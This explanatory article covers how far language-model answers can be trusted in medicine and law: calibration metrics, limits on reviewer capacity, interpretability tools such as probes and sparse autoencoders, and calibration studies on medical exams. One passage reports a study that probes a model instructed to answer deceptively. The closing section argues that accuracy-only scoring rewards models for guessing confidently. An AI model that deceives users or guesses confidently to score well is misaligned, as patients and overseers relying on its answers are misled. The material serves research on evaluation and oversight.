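# Trust in language-model outputs in high-stakes work, and the use of interpretability tools in medicine and biology

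## What trusting a model's answer requires, and what interpretability tools do

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, then produces text one piece at a time. People now ask these programs about symptoms, drug doses, court deadlines and laboratory results. Related programs learn from DNA, proteins, cells or medical images instead of sentences, and some predict whether a mutation causes disease. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks.

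In high-stakes domains such as medicine, law and genetic diagnosis, a wrong answer can cause serious harm, so a person who acts on a model's answer needs a reason to believe it. The obvious reason is the model's record of how often its answers have been right. A newer one is interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent and how they produce its outputs. Researchers developed many interpretability methods on language models, then applied them to models of DNA, proteins and blood samples. There they hope to catch wrong predictions and perhaps also discover undocumented facts about biology.

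### Three questions about one answer

"Can I trust this model?" combines three questions: whether the model is accurate on average, whether this particular answer is right, and whether the person reading the answer can tell whether it is right.

A model can easily be accurate overall but unreliable on a particular question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about drug interactions and gets 950 right. Of those questions, 900 concern common drugs, and the model gets 98% of them (882) right. The other 100 concern unusual combinations, and it gets only 68 of them right. A pharmacist asking about an unusual combination faces roughly a one-in-three chance of error, which she couldn't tell from the overall accuracy of 95%. Even the 68% is an average over 100 questions, so it doesn't establish whether the answer to her question is right.

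Developers try to narrow this gap by attaching a confidence score to each answer. The score is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Researchers can measure calibration directly, for instance on medical exam questions. But a model that attached 95% confidence to all 1,000 of the pharmacist's answers would be calibrated overall and still not help her find the 50 wrong ones.

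She also needs a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, three right answers might have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every answer has a confidence of 95%, every pair ties, and since ties count half, the AUROC is 0.5.

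AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence above leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but changes the calibration. AUROC also doesn't reflect how common errors are, which affects how many alarms are real. If 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, a fairly good detector that flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones will flag 90 errors and 990 correct answers, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

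Whether the user can tell is a question about people, and researchers have studied it much less than the other two. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, all of which their inventors had justified as helping users make decisions. Of the 22 test sets used for at least two of the methods, fifteen were multiple choice, and only two combined a real application, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard. The reviewers judged that none involved a task where a bad decision has bad consequences. That judgement is strict, since the 22 include two collections of medical questions, but it is defensible because no patient depends on the answer to a test item.

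The same review separates sources of uncertainty that a single confidence figure can blur. One is information that fits more than one answer. If two patients have identical symptoms but one has flu and the other has allergies, no amount of training would let a model tell them apart from those symptoms, so it should give a probability. Another is a mismatch between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is now used on. A clinic would soon face both problems, but only one of the 22 test sets deliberately contained the first kind of uncertainty, and nearly half of the methods that learn from labelled examples had no test for the second.

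Asking users whether they feel able to judge an answer is not enough either. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of a program that carries out tasks on a computer. They found errors faster and reported more confidence when a new display stated the task's requirements and the program's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer that the user could have checked, can therefore grow while users feel better informed. Trials with patients, doctors and lawyers measure how often overreliance happens.

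### Why trust gets harder to justify as more depends on it

Some answers are easy to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a cited ruling exists. According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, overseeing a machine takes less effort than doing the work oneself only when a bounded check like this exists. Unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have no such check, and verifying an answer takes as much competence as producing it. The paper's example is checking a mathematical proof. A difficult diagnosis is more like the proof than the citation, and patients who ask a model about one usually do so because they lack the competence to make it themselves.

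Institutions can hire only a limited amount of that competence. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the expert time each one takes, and C is the expert time available. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed staff of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The inequality is an uncalibrated hypothesis, and Naito exempts AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff because the number of patients limits the volume there, a limit that courts, patent offices and journals don't have.

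Using AI can also erode the expertise needed to check it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy at several centres. After doctors began using AI to spot adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous), the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort might explain some of the fall. Gan and Gan also compare two automated checkers in a numerical model with assumed inputs. With the better checker, an organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff no longer practise. With the weaker one, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The comparison illustrates why testing human reviewers with the software on gives little assurance about how well they would perform without it.

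Delayed feedback also makes it harder to judge whether a model can be trusted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) ties the cost of verification to how long feedback takes to arrive and to the scarcity of experienced people. A lawyer who trusts a wrong filing deadline finds out within weeks. A laboratory that reports a harmful mutation as harmless may find out only when a tumour appears ten years later, after it has replaced the model several times. Sometimes nobody ever finds out whether the model was right, because when a patient gets one treatment on its advice, nobody observes what the alternative would have done. The record of outcomes needed to measure average accuracy therefore builds up most slowly in the work where people most want it.

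Wrong answers also look like right ones. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source. The fluency is harmful because people tend to judge a text true when it is easy to process, according to research that Naito cites. This habit is somewhat reasonable with human authors, whose muddled prose often reflects muddled knowledge, but a language model writes smoothly even when its knowledge is poor. Naito also reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Specialist reviewers had passed all of these papers. References are among the easiest parts of a paper to verify, so the reviewers most likely missed the errors because they didn't check, not because they lacked competence.

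People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists have studied this in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers required far more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. Professional observers did not differ reliably from novices.

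There are reasons for caution in applying this finding to people who review a model's text. The observers were searching images, and the shift was larger when they learned after every image whether they had been right, which reviewers of medical or legal answers seldom do. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a sign that the published literature may exaggerate. The effect also reduces the benefit of a better model without eliminating it. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer misses 7% of the errors, 35 get through. If only 10 are wrong and the reviewer misses 30%, 3 get through. A fiftyfold reduction in the model's errors therefore produces roughly a twelvefold reduction in the errors that reach the user.

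Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people alert to a system's errors rises sharply as those errors become rarer, according to a summary of their work in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They conclude that an organisation may do better with a system that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, since people then know where to look for errors.

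### What a clean record proves, and what growing use does to it

Suppose a tester checks n answers and finds no errors. How high could the true error rate still be?

If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 checks with no errors, the upper bound is about 3%. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995. At ten minutes of expert time per answer, 3,000 checks take 500 hours. A single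 error among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the tester would then need about 4,700 checks in total, with no further errors, to bring it back below 1 in 1,000.

The formula assumes that each check is drawn independently from the cases that matter. Lonkar points out that pages from one document or invoices from one supplier may not meet this condition, and 3,000 answers about the same 100 patients would not meet it either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that test inputs must represent real-world inputs, and that success must carry over to cases outside the test. Three thousand correct answers to textbook questions bound the error rate only on textbook questions. Strictly speaking, the count must restart with each new version of the model.

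Kaur also works out how far a test with no failures should shift an opinion. For a fixed number of trials, such a result is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of almost 14. The same result lowers the odds of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by a factor of only 1.3, which is close to no evidence.

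The other calculation is about growth in use. Total errors equal the error rate times the number of uses, so if the error rate falls tenfold while use grows a hundredfold, total errors rise tenfold. In Naito's milder example, volume triples, the error rate halves, and total errors rise by half. Fixed review capacity makes the problem worse. In an invented example, reviewers can examine 10,000 answers in a given period and catch 90% of the errors they see.

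| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Answers examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 9 |
| Errors that reach users | 10 | 991 |

Each answer from the newer model is a tenth as likely to be wrong before review, but about a hundred times as many errors get through. Whether this is a bad outcome depends on what the extra 990,000 answers replaced. People are much better off if they would otherwise have relied on human judgements with a 2% error rate, but they may not be if they would have asked nobody and waited. Naito thinks that in high-loss domains society should set its tolerance by the absolute number of serious failures. That seems right for a regulator, but less so for a patient choosing between a model and nothing.

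The reviewers in the table's right-hand column picked their 10,000 answers at random. If a score led them instead to 10,000 answers that contained half of the 1,000 errors, they would catch 450 rather than 9. Interpretability researchers hope to find such a score among the numbers a model computes before it answers.

### Four tools for looking inside

A language model splits its input into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, usually thousands, for each piece. This list is called an activation. When researchers use an activation, or a summary of several, as a numerical description of an input, they call it an embedding. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every possible next piece of text, and these scores determine what it writes.

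A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The standard form is

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. Let x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2. Then w·x = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding b gives 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67. If the property is "this answer is correct", the probe puts the probability at 67%. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from many answers that they have already marked right or wrong and adjust the weights until p fits the marks. The language model itself stays as it was.

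A probe has thousands of numbers to draw on, so it may succeed for uninteresting reasons, such as memorising which words occurred. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers assign random labels to words and measure how well the same kind of probe learns them. If the probe reaches 90% accuracy on the real property and 85% on the random labels, most of the 90% comes from memorisation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, used shuffled labels as a control. It also put each question and its reversed version in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe was never tested on the reverse of a question it had trained on.

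A probe finds only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary, where a feature is one direction in that dictionary, which may or may not match a human concept. Two equations describe it:

f = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first equation is the encoder. The matrix W_e scores every feature against the activation x, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the features with nonzero scores to produce x̂, an approximation of x. These features are columns of W_d. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b_e and b_d so that x̂ is close to x even though few entries of f are active.

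In a small example, the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, and the same directions serve for both scoring and rebuilding. The scores are 3, 4 and 5. If σ keeps only the largest, f = (0, 0, 5) and x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reproduces x exactly with one feature. For x = (3, 3.5), the third score is 4.6 and x̂ = (2.76, 3.68), a small error. A real dictionary has thousands of directions. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company's account of its work on a DNA model from the Arc Institute, uses these equations with a σ that keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated stretch of DNA can have more active features than a simple one.

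The equations produce directions without names. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strongly active and guessing what they have in common, and the guess may be wrong. The copy is also incomplete. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21 for copies made with a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. The dictionary therefore missed some of what the model computed. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

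Attribution estimates how much each input or feature contributed to a prediction. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Suppose a model's score for "malignant" is 2 × f₁ − 0.5 × f₂, and in one case f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = 6. The gradients are 2 and −0.5, so the score is most sensitive to f₁. But f₁ contributes only 0.2 to this score, while f₂ contributes −3. Ranking features by sensitivity and ranking them by contribution are both valid, so readers need to know which ranking a chart of "important features" shows.

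Real models don't simply add up their features, so estimates of each feature's effect can mislead. For example, if a score equals the larger of two features with values 5 and 4, removing the first lowers the score by 1 and removing the second changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 5.

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction to see how its output changes. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the first two numbers of an activation add up to more than zero. For x = (2, −1, 0.5), the sum is 1 and the answer is "yes". Adding twice the direction (−1, 0, 0) changes x to (0, −1, 0.5), so the sum becomes −1 and the answer changes to "no". Researchers can also remove a feature by subtracting its contribution, which is called ablation. In the SAE example, subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 0). A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a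 model, so careful researchers compare the chosen direction with random ones and check that the output still makes sense. The technique is still new in DNA models. In February 2025, Goodfire reported only "early signs of life" and called steering Evo 2 considerably more complex than steering a language model.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from an activation, but not whether the model uses that property in its computation. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, the first encoding the patient's true diagnosis and the second encoding the diagnosis named most recently in the notes. If the later layers use only the second number, a probe on the first can be right every time, but the model will still repeat the most recently named diagnosis, and changing the first number won't affect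 the output.

A model's activations can contain information about the correct answer even when its output is wrong. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on the trials that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* similarly reports that the direction of causation was readable in the activations of models whose yes-or-no answers failed to express it.

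When a probe decodes the correct answer from a model's activation but the model answers wrongly, the information may still be present in the model's output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model chooses between answers A and B by taking the higher score. The score for A is always 5, and the score for B is 1 when B is correct and 0 when it is not. The model always answers A. A probe will be right on every error, but anyone could also read the correct answer from the score for B. To find out where information is lost, researchers have to compare what they can decode from the activation with what they can decode from the scores on the same trials. Even a clear difference would not show that the missing information caused the error.

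Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues located the direction that a probe reads, removed it from the activations and measured whether the model's performance changed. Tiwari and colleagues ran a finer version of this test on a probe that reads whether a factual statement is true, using a model instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random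 features flipped 1%.

The contrast is real, but the headline figure overstates it. When the researchers built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The study is also a preprint about one model and one narrow task. In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The researchers had found features that change the model's answers, but not a way to control its honesty.

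### Checking a prediction and learning from a model

How much the distinction matters depends on what the tool is for. To check predictions, a hospital might run a probe alongside a model and send doubtful answers to a doctor. Such a probe can be useful even if it reads nothing the model uses, as long as it separates right answers from wrong ones on new cases. The relevant evidence is its AUROC and false-alarm rate on those cases. However, a probe that reads something incidental may stop working when the hospital changes its note template; Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which highly accurate probes had exploited the format of the task. A doctor who wants to know why the model called a mutation harmful needs to know which features the model used, because features that are merely present do not explain its answer.

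The other use of interpretability tools is to learn what a model has picked up from its data when it predicts something well and people do not know how. Probes are of limited help because they need labels for something nobody has yet described. SAEs are more promising because their features come without labels. Goodfire says one aim of its work on Evo 2 is to extract "previously hidden biological knowledge", but it mostly reports features that match known biology. These features are active on the parts of DNA that code for proteins, on certain RNA molecules, and on sequences left behind by viruses. Such matches are a sensible first test of the method, but biologists learn nothing new from them. A feature that matches nothing in the textbooks could be a discovery or an accident of the dictionary. Finding out which requires running an experiment or collecting data that was not used to train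 the model.

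## Medical exam questions: does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

Medical exams are convenient for testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy because they come with answer keys. Researchers can use the key to check each answer, but they also need a score for the model's confidence in it. They can get that score in several ways, which often give different results.

### Where a confidence score comes from

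A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it gives to the answer token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, and the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token such as "B". A researcher can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. The result depends on which tokens the researcher counts. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that one model often gave the Arabic spelling of an option letter a higher probability than the Latin one. Counting only Latin letters, instead of both, changed the model's predicted option on 35% of the Arabic questions.

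A prompt can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, even one whose developer doesn't release token probabilities. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it can be far from the token probability. In one test in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 99.8%, while the average probability of its chosen option was 65.7%.

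The third source is agreement among repeated answers. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a researcher can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines this count with stated confidence. If 12 of 20 answers are A, with an average stated confidence of 80%, and 8 are B, with an average of 90%, then A scores 12 × 80 / 20 = 48 and B scores 36. The model's answer is A, with a confidence of 48. The drawback is that the model has to generate 20 answers to each question.

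### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 42 of them (70%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

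The ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, and it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It is also easy to game. The model in the example got 64 of 100 answers right, so assigning 64% confidence to every answer would bring the ECE to zero. The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.250 for the original scores, 0.230 for a flat 64%, and 0.225 if the model instead gives 70% and 55% to the two groups. The ECE is zero for both corrected versions, but the Brier score is lower for the one that still separates the groups.

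### Correcting overconfidence with one number

Mariya tested two open models that are small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general model, and Jais-adapted-7B-chat is extended for Arabic. Both answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

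Both models were badly overconfident in both languages, with expected calibration errors from 0.242 to 0.486. Qwen assigned more than 99% confidence to its answers on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were correct.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. A model gives each option k a score z_k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

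The temperature T is normally 1. If four options have scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 97%. With T = 4, the scores shrink to 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the same option is still on top but gets 53%, so the model's answer and accuracy don't change. To choose T, a researcher takes questions with known answers and finds the value that makes the correct options most probable overall. Mariya fitted T on half of the questions, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The best values for Qwen were 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic. Fitting T removed 82% to 93% of the ECE across the four combinations of model and language.

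Temperature scaling only lowers the model's confidence in all its answers, without adding information about which ones are wrong. After scaling, 98% of Jais's Arabic answers had confidence close to 27% or 33%, while guessing would be right 24% of the time. The ECE was fairly low, at 0.042, but a reader could hardly use the confidence scores to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Guaranteed coverage and useless answer sets

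Split conformal prediction gives the reader a set of options instead of one answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works as follows:

1. Set aside m questions with known answers. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high value means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the m values, and take the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
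3. For a new question, include every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose the nine values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95. For α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth value, 0.75, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 25%. A new question with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 6% and 4% gets a set of one option, while a question with 30%, 28%, 26% and 16% gets a set of three.

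If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its value is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate.

A poor model often gives the correct option a low probability, so q is high and its sets meet the coverage guarantee by including most of the options. Mariya found coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings tested. But with a 90% target, Jais's sets for Arabic questions contained 89% of the options on average, and random selection would need 90% for the same coverage. Two-thirds of these questions got a set containing every option, which necessarily includes the right one. For overall coverage to be 90%, the sets for the other third must have contained the right answer only about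 70% of the time.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it doesn't apply to the particular sets a reader would most like to act on. When Qwen's set had only one option, that option was correct 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Coverage was also only 78% for the 128 surgery questions in Arabic.

Another use of confidence is selective answering, where the model answers only the questions it is most confident about and leaves the rest to someone else. Mariya ranked questions by the gap between the scores of the top two options and kept the fifth with the largest gaps.

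| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 0.386 | 0.486 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average share of options in a 90% set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Error rate, all questions | 44% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| Error rate, most confident fifth | 10% | 35% | 45% | 54% |

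Qwen in English has the worst expected calibration error (ECE) after scaling, but its confidence is by far the most useful for deciding which questions to answer. The benefit of selective answering tracks AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, rather than ECE. Even in this best case, the model leaves four-fifths of the questions unanswered and gets one in ten of the rest wrong.

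The two collections differ in subject and difficulty, so the table doesn't show that Arabic causes the worse results. Jais also picked option C for 60% of the Arabic questions.

### Larger models are better calibrated, but not uniformly

Results from small models are weak evidence about commercial ones. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked each model to rate its confidence in its own answers from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy at 90.4%, but its ECE was 0.094.

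These errors are much smaller than those of the 7B models, though stated confidence and token probability are different signals. The errors are probably also slightly overestimated, because with only 100 questions per specialty, a model that always stated 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time would still show an average gap of about 2.4 points by chance.

The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that the correct answers may be more ambiguous in that specialty. If so, some of the measured overconfidence could be due to the answer key.

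High accuracy makes a low ECE easier to achieve, even if the model states nearly the same confidence every time. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on a Polish specialist exam in child psychiatry. According to *Comparison of GPT-5 Responses With the Official Results*, it got 97 of 120 questions right, and its confidence ratings on a five-point scale were significantly higher for right answers. The paper suggests using the ratings as a measure of accuracy. But the reported test statistic (U = 944, from 97 × 23 = 2,231 pairs of right and wrong answers) corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, and several wrong answers had the top rating. The ratings may therefore be of little use for deciding which answers to check, even though the difference was statistically significant.

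Results for more recent models come from outside medicine and don't support a general claim that language models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and its Brier score of 0.103 was about as good as a human volunteer's (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

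In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Good calibration may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. On questions about local culture in many languages, *MSQA* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital would therefore need to measure calibration for its own model and kind of question.

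### Warnings and missing answers

Real patients' records are often incomplete, and a well-calibrated model should become less confident when facts are missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to test whether models do this, using 500 MedMCQA questions with GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

In one experiment, researchers added notes to the questions, from a remark that some details might be incomplete to a warning that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. Stated confidence barely changed, going from 81% without a note to 80% with the strongest one for GPT-5, and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. The researchers interpret this as a failure to account for uncertainty. That seems too harsh, because the notes left the clinical facts intact and accuracy barely changed either. There is no reason for a model to lower its confidence if a false warning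 leaves its accuracy unchanged. The warnings also had some useful effect, reducing wrong answers with high stated confidence from 18% to 13% of all questions for GPT-4o, and from 25% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini.

The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5 lowered its average stated confidence to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The figures for LLaMA are inconsistent, with more confident wrong answers than wrong answers in total.

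It is troubling that a model would pick a wrong treatment four times out of five when it could decline. However, the replacement option wasn't quite true, because the question still contained enough information to determine the answer, which was no longer on the list. A student who knew the material might well pick the nearest remaining option. "None of the above" would have been a fairer test of whether the models detected that the correct answer was missing, and deleting a laboratory result from the question would have been a better test of how they handle missing information.

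### Medical images

Overconfidence looks more consistent in open models that answer questions about medical images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, mostly on radiology images. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every model, with gaps ranging from 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated, and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

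Recalibration did help. Platt scaling uses questions with known answers to fit a sigmoid curve that maps each confidence score to a new one. For the mid-sized models, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. But it kept the scores in the same order, so the AUROC didn't change.

Better ranking of answers by how likely they are to be correct requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score for how much the model's output changed when they altered the image, since an answer that doesn't depend on the image is suspect. This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models.

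Training can also improve how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a penalty based on the Brier score, using versions of each question with the image blacked out or the wrong options changed. On new questions from the collection used for training, one of the models, MedGemma-4B, reached an AUROC of 0.926 with an ECE of 0.184. A prompting method had a much better ECE of 0.050 but an AUROC of only 0.693, because its scores clustered around the average accuracy. The trained model is the better starting point, since a correction like Platt scaling could reduce its ECE without lowering its AUROC. But on two other collections, its AUROC was only 0.640 and 0.514. The second contained hard questions that the model got right less than a quarter of the time, and no method could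 usefully separate right answers from wrong ones there.

Commercial models differ in which confidence signal works. Han and colleagues gave four of them 94 ultrasound cases. For Gemini 3 Pro, stated confidence was nearly useless (AUROC 0.53), while agreement among 20 answers reached 0.79 and the combined score 0.83. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the confidence stated with the first answer did slightly better (0.71) than agreement (0.67). With so few cases, only the difference for Gemini is clear. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, which is even less informative.

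### Does scoring reward confident guessing?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. If the test deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 1.8 points on average, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 75%.

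Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests that count only right answers help hallucinations persist. They trace hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. They show that even if every training text were true, the model would make errors on facts that lack repeated support. The usual dose of a common drug appears in many texts, but a detail from a single case report may appear only once. Later training could teach the model to decline questions about such details, but these tests discourage it from doing so.

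There is decent evidence that the incentive exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests on popular leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in developers' reports on nine recent models. They also cite OpenAI's report that training on human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse. Senoglu and colleagues' results also fit, since stated confidence improved when training penalised miscalibration.

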